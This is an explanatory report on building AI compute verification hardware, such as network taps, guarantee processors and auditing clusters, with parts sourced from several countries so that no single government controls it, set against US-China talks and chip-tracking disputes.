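# Making AI verification hardware in several countries so that no single government controls it

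## What AI verification hardware is and why it matters who makes it

AI verification hardware is equipment for checking that AI computers are doing what their owner has declared or agreed. It includes security features on AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sealed casings that reveal tampering, and isolated computers on which auditors can repeat a sample of the work. Researchers propose it mainly for agreements between governments that do not trust one another, above all the United States and China. The government with jurisdiction over the equipment's maker could abuse its power over that maker, and its jurisdiction can extend to firms and factories abroad. One answer is to source the equipment from several countries, so that no single government controls it. No such supply chain exists as of December 2026, so the evidence on how one might work comes from published designs,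 chip security research, nuclear arms control, shared international projects and recent trade disputes.

### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party whose AI computers are being inspected, and the verifier is the party that wants proof of compliance. In an agreement between the United States and China, each government would be both. For example, they might agree to declare every training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above a certain size, along with the safety tests the finished model has passed. China would then be the prover and the United States the verifier when a Chinese company trains a large model, and the roles would swap when an American company does.

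*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, sets out two distinct goals for the verifier. The first is to check whether the declared run was what the prover said it was, meaning that the model came from the stated data, code and amount of computing and has the properties claimed for it. The second is to find out whether the prover carried out any undeclared runs, either on spare capacity in a known data centre or in a hidden one. Hardware helps a good deal with known data centres but much less with hidden ones, because nobody can attach a device to a data centre they have not found. For hidden data centres, the paper relies more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. It covers only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, so smaller users would not be checked.

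Verification relies on devices because the prover's models, data and code are commercially and militarily valuable, and it would be very reluctant to let a rival's inspectors read them. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, note that a neutral third party could in principle look at the secrets and announce only whether the rules were kept, but that it would be extremely hard to find one that all the major powers trust. They propose using a device instead.

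### The main devices

Some of the checking can happen on the AI chip. Secure boot makes a chip start up only with approved software. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted against outsiders while the chip works on it, and lets the chip prove cryptographically what software it is running. A chip with such features could log traces of its activity for later analysis. According to Baker and colleagues, some versions are already common because customers want them for ordinary cybersecurity. However, they were not designed for treaties. Petrie and colleagues observed that in April 2025 confidential computing on graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chips) did not yet cover jobs spread over several GPUs, which is how companies train large models. Nvidia, the leading maker, had suggested that its next generation would add this. More fundamentally, the verifier must trust whoever designed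 and made the chip, and reliably matching a finished chip to its published design is still an open research problem.

The guarantee processor is a proposed second chip that would handle all data and instructions going into or out of the AI chip. It would sign statements about them, such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing", without giving the exact figure. It could also enforce rules, for instance by stopping a training run at an agreed limit. Petrie and colleagues would seal both chips in a secure enclosure. If someone tried to open it, a self-contained circuit would wipe the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip. The design's proponents say they are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

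A network tap copies or records the traffic on a data link, in this case between AI chips. It might store the traffic itself or only a hash, a short fingerprint that later shows whether anyone has changed the data. Auditors would compare the record with what the prover declared. Some versions could be fitted to chips already in use, which is a large advantage over redesigning the chips. Firms already sell network taps for monitoring computer networks, but Baker and colleagues leave open whether any existing product would work here or engineers must design a new one. There is also no established method yet for confirming, from a cluster's traffic, that it ran the declared job and nothing else. The same paper describes a cruder device, an analog sensor such as a power meter, which would help estimate a data centre's total computing.

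Trusted clusters, which are small groups of auditing computers with no outside connection, would do the comparing. The prover would load its code, its data and a saved state of the model onto a cluster, which would repeat part of the training and check the result against the recorded fingerprints. Ordinary servers could probably do the arithmetic, but there is not yet a cluster that two rival governments have both physically secured. Baker and colleagues list building one as future work. They also warn that a prover might craft code and data that pass a partial rerun while concealing what really happened, and tests for this still need to be developed. Across the whole field, they judged in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack.

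### Three things a controlling government could do

If the two countries adopt the guarantee processor and a single factory makes every unit, whichever government controls that factory could do three kinds of harm. Protecting against one kind does little to protect against the others.

A government that controls production could cut off supply by refusing to export new devices or by withholding spare parts and software. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could be required to install a firmware update about every three months, and would block the AI chip from operating if they didn't. These updates keep security current, but a government able to withhold them could shut down a rival's data centres without physical access to them. Inspecting devices doesn't prevent this, because even a device with no hidden flaws is useless if it never arrives or stops working. The remedies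 are a second source (an independent supplier qualified to make the same part or an equivalent) outside that government's reach, a stock of spares, and shared control over updates. Petrie and colleagues' proposal already allows for shared control, since a quorum of states could hold the power to set and change the rules. Baker and colleagues likewise want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

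A government that controls the factory could make the devices report falsely, either to hide an undeclared training run if it is the prover's government or to support a false accusation if it is the verifier's. It could use a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. It might also leave the chips physically flawless and forge their reports, if the factory kept copies of the secret keys with which the devices sign them. Spares from the same factory wouldn't help, because they would have the same problem. Useful safeguards include inspecting what the factory delivers, controlling how the keys are created, and having a second device from an unconnected maker measure the same thing, so that a disagreement between the two exposes a false report.

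It could also make the devices leak the prover's secrets. A guarantee processor or a tap has access to a great deal of information and could leak some of it while still making accurate official reports, so comparing reports would not expose the leak. Adding a second device with access to the same secrets also adds a second possible leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two makers has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that both are corrupt, and so could agree on a false report, is 1%, but the chance that at least one is corrupt, and so could leak, is 19%. The remedy is to keep the devices inside the prover's building, route everything they send through equipment the prover controls, and let out only short messages in an agreed form, signed so that the prover can block them but not alter them. Some designs also try to avoid needing any chip that both sides trust.

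So buying from several countries helps directly with the first harm, and it helps with the second if the cross-checking is careful. It can make the third worse unless the containment is good.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Fears of leaking and of stopped supply already arise in the trade in ordinary AI chips. Nvidia sold its H20 chip to China under American export controls. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for it, and in July Nvidia said that sales would resume. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor security risks" in the chip, meaning hidden ways in for someone other than the owner. The regulator's statement, reported in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported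 chips. It added that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

Nvidia denied it, saying its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The accusation identified no particular flaw, so the episode is evidence of distrust, not of a back door. Even the distrust may be partly tactical. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 China restricted its purchase to special circumstances such as university research. Observers quoted in BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) disagreed about whether the motive was security, support for Chinese chipmakers or leverage in trade talks. The motive may not matter much for a verification agreement, since a government that wanted to refuse a rival's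 device could raise the same objection, sincerely or not.

The trade has since dwindled. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Nvidia was selling only small amounts of the H200 to China, and that Beijing had been slow to approve buyers. Washington also requires the chips to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China so that it can collect a 25% tariff. A suspicious buyer of verification devices would surely object to such a detour. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December Nvidia had said it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

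### American proposals to check where chips are

The tracking proposals the Chinese regulator objected to have come close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, aims to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. Its original text, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days of enactment. In July 2025, the White House also called for exploring such features in its AI Action Plan.

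One popular method of locating a chip relies on signal delay, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which uses a secret key to answer with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. A late answer proves little, because a slow network also causes delay. The method depends on the key existing only inside the chip, since anyone with a copy could answer from somewhere else. Developers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips, so it is further along in development than most verification hardware.

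The bill became less strict as it advanced. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had still called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's own staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The draft at that point let companies choose between facility inspections, written attestations and location signals.

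By December 4 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. As Eastland describes it, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A few days earlier, Nvidia had announced that some AI cloud providers outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of chips for American government audits and already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia announced the system openly, so it is not a back door, but China would have little reason to accept it as neutral because one company makes it and it serves one government's audits.

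### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

The United States and China are discussing AI but have not yet made any agreement that would need these devices. Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). They did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In mid-November, according to VOA (2026), the channel was not yet operating and communication still ran mostly through direct contact between senior officials. That week the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, its technology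 supply-chain initiative, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an official Chinese account that mentions no AI agreement. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks included that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) *Trump and Xi agreed to keep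 humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Data-centre devices would be a poor fit for that promise in any case, because the promise concerns how commanders use AI systems, not how large a training run was. Petrie and colleagues count checks on military systems among their more speculative ideas, since it would be very hard to stop a state from swapping out the chip once a conflict began. A rule about declaring large training runs would suit the hardware much better. As of early December 2026, the two governments have no such rule, and no agreement in force between them requires verification hardware.

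## Reducing the number of parts that must be trusted

Sourcing a part from several countries is slow and expensive, so the first task is to limit how many parts need it. Designers can sort parts by whose assurance would fail if the part did not work correctly. Both the prover and the verifier must trust some parts. Other parts matter to only one of them and belong to that party's trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for its assurance to hold. Neither party has to trust the rest, because another device would detect their errors.

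A part that both sides must trust is the hardest to source, because it must either come from a maker that neither government can corrupt or be simple enough for both to inspect. If only one side must trust a part, that side can choose a maker it trusts without the other's approval. A part that neither side needs to trust can come from almost anywhere, including a rival's factory.

The shared group should exclude complex chips, because there is no accepted way to prove that one is free of back doors. Baker and colleagues point out that even a chip that matched its published design could have a back door in the design itself.

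### A design with no shared chips

In June 2026, Cankaya proposed a system in which no digital part has to be trusted by both sides. The proposal, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and Cankaya invites experts to correct it. Nobody has built the system. Cankaya assumes that both governments are extremely capable attackers but want to avoid getting caught. Such an attacker has to evade detection every time, so several imperfect checks can add up to a good deterrent.

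Suppose the United States wants to check a Chinese data centre. It would fit a network tap to every link between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The tap hashes incoming requests and outgoing answers and sends the hashes to the United States. It runs no software and does not interpret what it hashes. The United States must trust the chip inside the tap, because a corrupt one might skip the traffic from a secret job. China doesn't have to trust that chip, but it needs to see everything the tap sends out, because users' data and possibly whole models pass through the tap.

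A fibre splitter lets China check that the tap sends out only hashes. The hashes leave the tap as light in a glass fibre, and the splitter divides the light so that both governments receive the same stream. China has its own copy of the traffic, so it recomputes the hashes on its own machines and compares them with the stream. If a hidden circuit put a piece of a model into the stream, the two would not match.

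A corrupt tap could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. China therefore passes the stream through its own gateway, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on in batches or at random intervals. The gateway could alter the evidence the United States relies on, so a second splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the American device, which checks that nothing has changed. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could also carry a message. Each side instead records when the hashes arrive.

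China keeps the original records and a list of which hashes belong to which job. The United States does not have to trust the storage or the list, because an altered record no longer matches its hash and auditors can check any entry in the list against the records.

Later, the United States picks some hashes at random and asks for the records behind them. The request enters an isolated auditing room inside the Chinese data centre through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction. China supplies the records, and at least three small clusters of computers, each with its own supply chain, check them. China, the United States and a third party each trust a different cluster. Every cluster matches the records to the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the agreement allowed the job. Nothing leaves the room unless the clusters agree, and another splitter lets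 both governments see what leaves. The message is usually very short, such as only the hashes in question.

If a record is missing or doesn't match its hash, China has failed the check. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, or the clusters' results differ, the governments have to find out whether someone cheated or something broke. A corrupt American cluster could also return mismatched results to leak information, since each withheld result gives the United States one bit. The two sides would therefore agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate.

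Random sampling keeps the auditing room small. If a fraction *p* of jobs breaks the rules and the auditors check *n* jobs, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided a check never misses one. When 1% of jobs break the rules, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching a violation; when 0.1% do, it takes 3,000. These numbers don't depend on the size of the data centre, and Cankaya thinks the room might need only three server racks, which is little enough equipment for a country to source with great care. However, sampling can miss violations that make up a very small fraction of jobs, and at a site that handles 17 billion requests a day, even 0.1% is 17 million requests.

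The parts of this design sort as follows.

| Who must trust the part | Examples | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Fibre splitters, data diodes, shielding, analog sensors | Any maker, if both sides can inspect samples |
| Verifier only | The tap's hashing chip, the controller of the verifier's auditing cluster | A maker the verifier trusts |
| Prover only | The gateway, the machines that recompute hashes, the controller of the prover's auditing cluster | A maker the prover trusts |
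| Neither | The AI chips under inspection, the stored records, the fast processors that repeat jobs | Almost any maker |

### Why both sides can inspect the optical parts

Everything in the shared group is analog. The simplest kind of fibre splitter is two strands of glass with their cores fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. It contains no logic, so there is nowhere to hide a malicious instruction. A data diode can be almost as simple. It has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the receiving end, and splitters on the line let the prover watch for light travelling the wrong way. If a thorough inspection would destroy a part, the two sides can make that part easy to swap, so that either side can remove one without warning and take it to a laboratory.

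A device that receives the light is more complex than the glass. It needs a transceiver to turn the light into bits, and a fast transceiver contains a sophisticated signal processor. The transceiver is therefore one of the chips that one side or the other must trust.

Splitters also work only on fibre. Cankaya's earlier research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (last updated in April 2026), explains that a tap on a copper cable has to read the signal electronically and send it on, which requires complex chips and the cooperation of their makers. AI companies use copper for the short, very fast links inside a rack. Cankaya judges that a single NVL576 rack, which Nvidia is planning, would be large enough to train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026. Splitters couldn't observe that training directly, so the design relies on tapping the links that instructions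 must cross to enter the data centre and results must cross to leave it.

### Small trusted devices that direct fast untrusted ones

The auditing clusters have to repeat AI computations, and the processors fast enough to do that are far too complex to vet. Cankaya proposes putting each processor under the control of a small trusted device. Suppose China declares that a model, given a particular prompt, produced a certain list of numbers partway through its calculation. The American device sends the model and the prompt, but not the list, to an ordinary GPU. The GPU returns its own list, and the device compares the two.

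A corrupt GPU that received the expected list could return it without doing the work. Without the list, it can pass only by doing the calculation correctly. It might still return a wrong answer and cause a false alarm, but it can't easily hide a false declaration. The controller mainly routes data and compares numbers, so it could be an FPGA, a chip whose logic the buyer configures after manufacture.

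The method is vulnerable if the prover's government has tampered with the GPU. The prover supplies the inputs, so it could hide the expected answer among them for the GPU to copy. If China used Nvidia GPUs to audit an American data centre, for example, the American government would have jurisdiction over both the prover and the maker of the supposedly independent processor. It is therefore safer to choose a maker outside the jurisdiction of the prover's government, even for parts that neither side has to trust.

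That choice depends on whether different hardware can give identical answers. AI chips round their arithmetic, so two models of chip may get slightly different results if they add the same numbers in different orders. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also from MIRI, demonstrates that software can predict and reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly. The prover would have to record details such as the chip model, the software versions and how many requests it processed together. A verifier could then repeat the job, although more slowly, on ordinary processors from a maker it trusts. The evidence covers inference, the running of a finished model, and an agreement about training runs would need the same to be shown for training.

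In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues worked out a stricter way for a slow trusted chip to check a fast untrusted one. (An ASIC is a chip custom-made for one task.) They considered a government that trusts only an old foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) but wants the performance of a modern one. India's own chipmaking technology, for example, was then 25 years behind, and about 100 million times worse by a measure that multiplies chip area by energy use.

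In this scheme, the modern foundry makes a fast chip that produces an answer and a proof that it is right. The old foundry makes a slower chip that checks the proof. The calculation must consist of *d* layers of additions and multiplications, with *G* operations in each. Starting from the output, the checking chip sends random queries about each layer in turn, and the replies must be consistent with each other and with the original input. Apart from reading the input and output, the checker's work grows in proportion to *d* × log *G*, while repeating the calculation would take *d* × *G* operations. With a million operations in each layer, log *G* is only about 20.

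A wrong answer could still pass by luck, with a probability of roughly 5*d* log *G* divided by the size of the number system. This probability is tiny because the size is typically a huge prime. The bound holds whatever the untrusted chip does, even if it finds an answer hidden in the inputs. Cankaya's comparison offers a weaker guarantee.

It also takes far more resources. The pair of chips outperformed a single trusted chip only when the foundries' technology was more than a decade apart and the calculation broke down naturally into tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. The gain was then two- or threefold, in tasks such as the elliptic-curve arithmetic behind some cryptography. The method is poorly suited to calculations with many comparisons and to the rounded arithmetic of AI chips. The operator also had to take regular delivery of a hard drive of trusted data prepared in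 advance. A follow-up paper, *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), pointed out that the original comparison had left out the work of preparing this data. The division of labour still carries over to AI verification. A mature process, an older method of chipmaking available in more countries than the newest ones, may be good enough for the trusted part.

Cankaya's fallback plan uses a related method, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. No American machine would need to handle Chinese records, and the auditing room could be eliminated. One existing system took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (fragments of words). At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, an auditor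 could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. However, these proofs work with whole numbers, and no one has yet worked out how to combine them with an exact simulation of a GPU's rounding. The United States would still have to trust its taps.

### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., April 2026) specifies the tap in more detail. Its Secure Gateway Device sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world, where it hashes the traffic and removes hidden messages from it. Network traffic contains many values that a sender can choose freely and so use to hide messages. For instance, a client that picks port 5000 or port 5001 for each connection sends one secret bit each time, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device overwrites such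 values with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

Whoever chose the random numbers could also use them to send messages, so the two sides generate them jointly. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and a simple bitwise operation combines them, so neither side can control the result alone. Both sides then use splitters to confirm that the gateway used the agreed values.

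The hashes themselves could reveal secrets if the data behind them were easy to guess. A chatbot often streams its answer one token at a time, and a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier could hash every possible message in advance and look up each hash as it arrived. The paper recommends sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing many packets together.

They also estimate how much data a cheating prover could still smuggle out. The largest leak would be through the AI's answers. If auditors tolerate small rounding differences when they repeat a job, the prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Reproducing the rounding exactly would prevent most of this leakage. The prover could also leak about a kilobit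 a day by faking hardware failures at the normal rate.

The device exists only as a design and a Python simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues say the components are proven. Other researchers have built a traffic scrubber that works at 100 gigabits a second, and stock exchanges already use FPGA taps to record trading. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. But the existing scrubber runs on a reprogrammed network switch. An FPGA version would be easier to protect against tampering in the supply chain, but as of June nobody had built one. Progress on the wider system has also been slow. According to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for such taps, the engineering firm Amodo Design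 graded 17 strands of the hardware work and found six not started and seven not on track.

### Whether shared chips are really unnecessary

Cankaya recommends that researchers largely stop trying to make complex processors that two rival states can both trust. In theory, the design avoids the need for such processors, but it still has demanding requirements, some of which bring back the sourcing problem in a different form.

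Each side still needs chips that it trusts. Under the draft's rules, a government should distrust any chip that it did not make and assemble at home, however carefully it inspects the chip. Most countries could not meet that standard, including many that might otherwise supply the third auditing cluster. Cankaya wants the system to be ready within weeks or months, but acknowledges that securing a supply of processors for even one government takes years. The draft proposes to address this by keeping the trusted chips minimal and using FPGAs where possible. A foundry can't easily target a hardware Trojan at a circuit that the buyer will load later, although some features, such as the positions of the inputs and outputs, are fixed in advance. Germany already has an FPGA network card that technicians configure in a secure facility after manufacture, and the authorities have approved it for German,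 EU and NATO information up to the "secret" level. This is good evidence that one government can obtain a network device it trusts, but weaker evidence that it can obtain a whole auditing cluster it trusts.

The auditing clusters are harder to defend because they are programmable and handle the prover's secrets in readable form. Cankaya acknowledges that leaking even a few bits from the auditing room could matter. The proposed safeguards are isolation, very short outputs and comparison between clusters that share as few parts and as little code as possible. But some parts of the room are hard to duplicate. A single device has to feed the same data to all three clusters, and the draft leaves open how to secure that device and the power supply. The clusters may also run the same screening program, and one flaw in it could then defeat all three.

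The screening program, which may use AI to judge whether a job was allowed, could also make mistakes. Frequent false alarms would lead the verifier to ignore warnings, making cheating easier to hide. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual sources of false alarms before deployment and agreeing on a procedure for investigating them, but does not design the procedure.

Finally, the whole arrangement assumes that guards and sensors can stop anyone from sending data around the taps. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that this is feasible if the verifier tolerates a small amount of leakage, and the numbers in Cankaya's note on taps support this. One of the fastest demonstrated methods for getting data out of an isolated computer, using radio signals from its memory, managed about 1,000 bits a second at three metres. Smuggling out 0.1% of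 the output of a 100,000-GPU cluster would take at least 1.6 million bits a second. The same tolerance can't apply to the auditing room, where the danger is that the verifier's machines will leak the prover's secrets.

Good chips also don't protect against a corrupt guard or inspector. Cankaya suggests using teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. So a government that insists on hardware from several countries would probably also have to insist that the people who install and guard it come from several countries.

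## Finding which governments control each part

Once designers have reduced the number of parts that need trust, they have to find out who could interfere with those that remain. A part's brand is a poor guide to this. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the US government was drafting a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, the modules at each end of a fibre link. Cignal AI, in *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026), asked which modules would count as Chinese. Innolight, the largest Chinese maker, uses the brand TeraHop for its business outside China. A TeraHop module could contain a signal processor from Marvell and optics from Lumentum, both American firms, and be assembled in Malaysia. Cisco might also put its own label on a module that Innolight built.

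At least three governments could interfere with that TeraHop module, each at a different point. A buyer who wants to know which governments control a device therefore has to map its supply chain part by part.

### What to record for each part

Mapping which governments control a part starts with the firm that designs it, because the factory copies any back door in the design into every unit. The map must also include the firm's owner, who can give the designers orders, and the places where the part is made, packaged and tested. Packaging is easy to overlook, but Cankaya and colleagues, drawing on *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), list swapping the silicon during packaging as one of the attacks that no later update can repair. The government of the country where chips are packaged can also hold up chips made elsewhere, as happened in the 2025 dispute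 over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia.

The buyer next lists what the maker depends on, such as design software, licensed circuit designs, factory machines and raw materials. Finally, the buyer notes every government whose export law covers any of these, and every government whose import law could keep the finished device out.

Research into who controls a part could continue indefinitely, so how far it goes should depend on how much trust the part needs. Ilhan and colleagues likewise want the strictest assurance for the chips where an attack would do the most damage. The chip that holds a tap's secret key needs a great deal of research, but a glass splitter needs little because both sides can inspect it under a microscope.

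No bloc should expect to find a supply chain without foreign links. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) advise governments to map their dependencies layer by layer, and conclude that almost no country could make everything AI needs by itself. They write about whole AI industries, which are much harder to build at home than a network tap, but a tap depends on some of the same factories and materials.

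### A worked example with 3,000 taps

Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data links, each carrying 100 gigabits a second. Every link has three tap units, one from each of three blocs, for a total of 3,000 units. The United States leads one bloc, China leads another, and the third is a European group that wants to depend on neither.

On each fibre, one splitter diverts some of the light and a second divides that light equally among the three units. If the first splitter diverts a tenth of the light, each unit gets about 3% of the original light, so the receivers would have to be unusually sensitive.

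Each unit contains two fast optical receivers, one for each direction of traffic. An FPGA or a custom chip finds and hashes the packets. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so a flash memory chip stores it. A separate key-storage chip signs the results, and a slower transceiver sends them out. All of this sits on a circuit board. The firmware is mainly the FPGA's configuration, plus small programs inside the key-storage chip and the transceivers.

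The table lists some current suppliers by the location of their headquarters. A few would need to adapt a product.

| Part | United States | Europe | East Asia outside China | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA | AMD, Altera, Lattice, Microchip | NanoXplore, Cologne Chip | No large supplier | Gowin, Pango, Anlogic |
| Foundry for a custom chip | GlobalFoundries, Intel | X-FAB | TSMC, UMC, Samsung | SMIC, Hua Hong |
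| Optical transceiver | Coherent, Lumentum | Nokia, Smartoptics | Sumitomo Electric | Innolight, Eoptolink |
| Transceiver's signal processor | Broadcom, Marvell | Nokia, for its own equipment | NTT | Huawei, for its own equipment |
| Flash memory | Micron | Infineon | Winbond, Macronix | GigaDevice |
| Working memory, if needed | Micron | No large supplier | Samsung, SK Hynix, Nanya | CXMT |
| Key-storage chip | Microchip | Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics | Samsung, Nuvoton | Nationz |
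| Circuit board | TTM | AT&S | Unimicron, Meiko | Shennan Circuits |
| Software for configuring the FPGA | AMD, Altera | NanoXplore, open-source tools | No large supplier | Gowin, Pango |

Judging by company headquarters, each bloc seems to have a supplier for every part, except that Europe has gaps in working memory and signal processors. But a supplier's headquarters is only one of the places where a government could control a part. AMD, for instance, has no chip factories of its own and relies mostly on TSMC in Taiwan.

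### What older factories can make

Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer processes. The 28-nanometre process is mature, and buyers can choose from several suppliers: TSMC and UMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, GlobalFoundries in Germany, STMicroelectronics in France, SMIC in China and a TSMC joint venture in Japan.

The most advanced chips come from far fewer places. TSMC makes the large majority of them, with Samsung and Intel well behind. All three print the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML builds the machines' light sources in San Diego, so the American government has some control over the machines too.

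The tap's main job, hashing, is easy for an older chip. Cankaya and colleagues give figures for SHA-3, a public hashing standard, on the Virtex-7, a 28-nanometre FPGA that is more than a decade old. One hashing circuit handles about 34 gigabits a second and uses about 5,500 of the chip's basic logic cells. Three circuits can keep up with one direction of a 100-gigabit link. Six can cover both directions and would need about 33,000 of the roughly 500,000 cells in a mid-range FPGA.

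Getting the data into the chip is harder. A 100-gigabit signal often arrives as four streams of 25 gigabits a second each. NanoXplore's largest FPGA, a satellite chip made in France on a 28-nanometre process, has enough logic, but each of its inputs accepts only about 12.5 gigabits a second. The European bloc would need either a converter chip in front of the FPGA or a custom 28-nanometre chip with faster inputs.

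The receivers can also use older technology at this speed. A transceiver with four 25-gigabit streams needs only a fairly simple circuit to recover the signal's timing, so it can do without a signal processor. Faster links need one. Broadcom's latest, for modules that carry 1.6 terabits a second, requires a 3-nanometre process, according to Burke (2026), in *Broadcom’s DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell*. Some of Marvell's older chips for long-distance 400-gigabit modules use a 7-nanometre process, according to Lightwave's *Marvell 400G coherent DSP shipments exceed 100,000*. Two American vendors, Marvell and Cisco's subsidiary Acacia, dominated the supply of 400-gigabit processors for that long-distance market, according to Cignal AI's *Tracking the Coherent DSP Supply Chain 2026* (2026). If the agreement capped monitored links at 100 gigabits, it would need more taps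 but could avoid depending on these processors and their few suppliers.

The outgoing transceiver can be a basic one-gigabit model if the tap hashes packets in groups of 100. With 200-byte packets, a full 100-gigabit link carries 62.5 million packets a second in each direction. Hashing every packet separately, at 256 bits per hash, would produce 16 gigabits a second in each direction. Hashing them in groups of 100 reduces this to 160 megabits a second, so one transceiver can carry the hashes for both directions.

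That is still 625,000 hashes a second in each direction, far too many for a cheap key-storage chip to sign one by one. The FPGA could combine each second's hashes into a single hash for the key-storage chip to sign. Factories already make key-storage chips on processes of 40 nanometres and above.

The device needs separate working memory only if it has to delay traffic, as the Secure Gateway Device does. Delaying traffic of 100 gigabits a second by 10 milliseconds takes 125 megabytes, more than a typical mid-range FPGA can store internally. A tap that only hashes a copy of the traffic needs very little memory.

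So every chip in the example tap can be made with mature processes. The fast processors that repeat AI jobs in the auditing room need more advanced ones, but neither side has to trust those processors.

### Layers of control inside a transceiver

Transceivers show why the map needs several layers. Chinese firms lead in finished modules, supplying about two-thirds of the world's data-centre transceivers, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). The research firm TrendForce, quoted by I-Connect007, puts their share of contract manufacturing capacity in 2026 at about 56%. Innolight alone had more than $5 billion of data-centre revenue in 2025, ahead of China's Eoptolink and America's Coherent, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses 19B in 2025* (2026).

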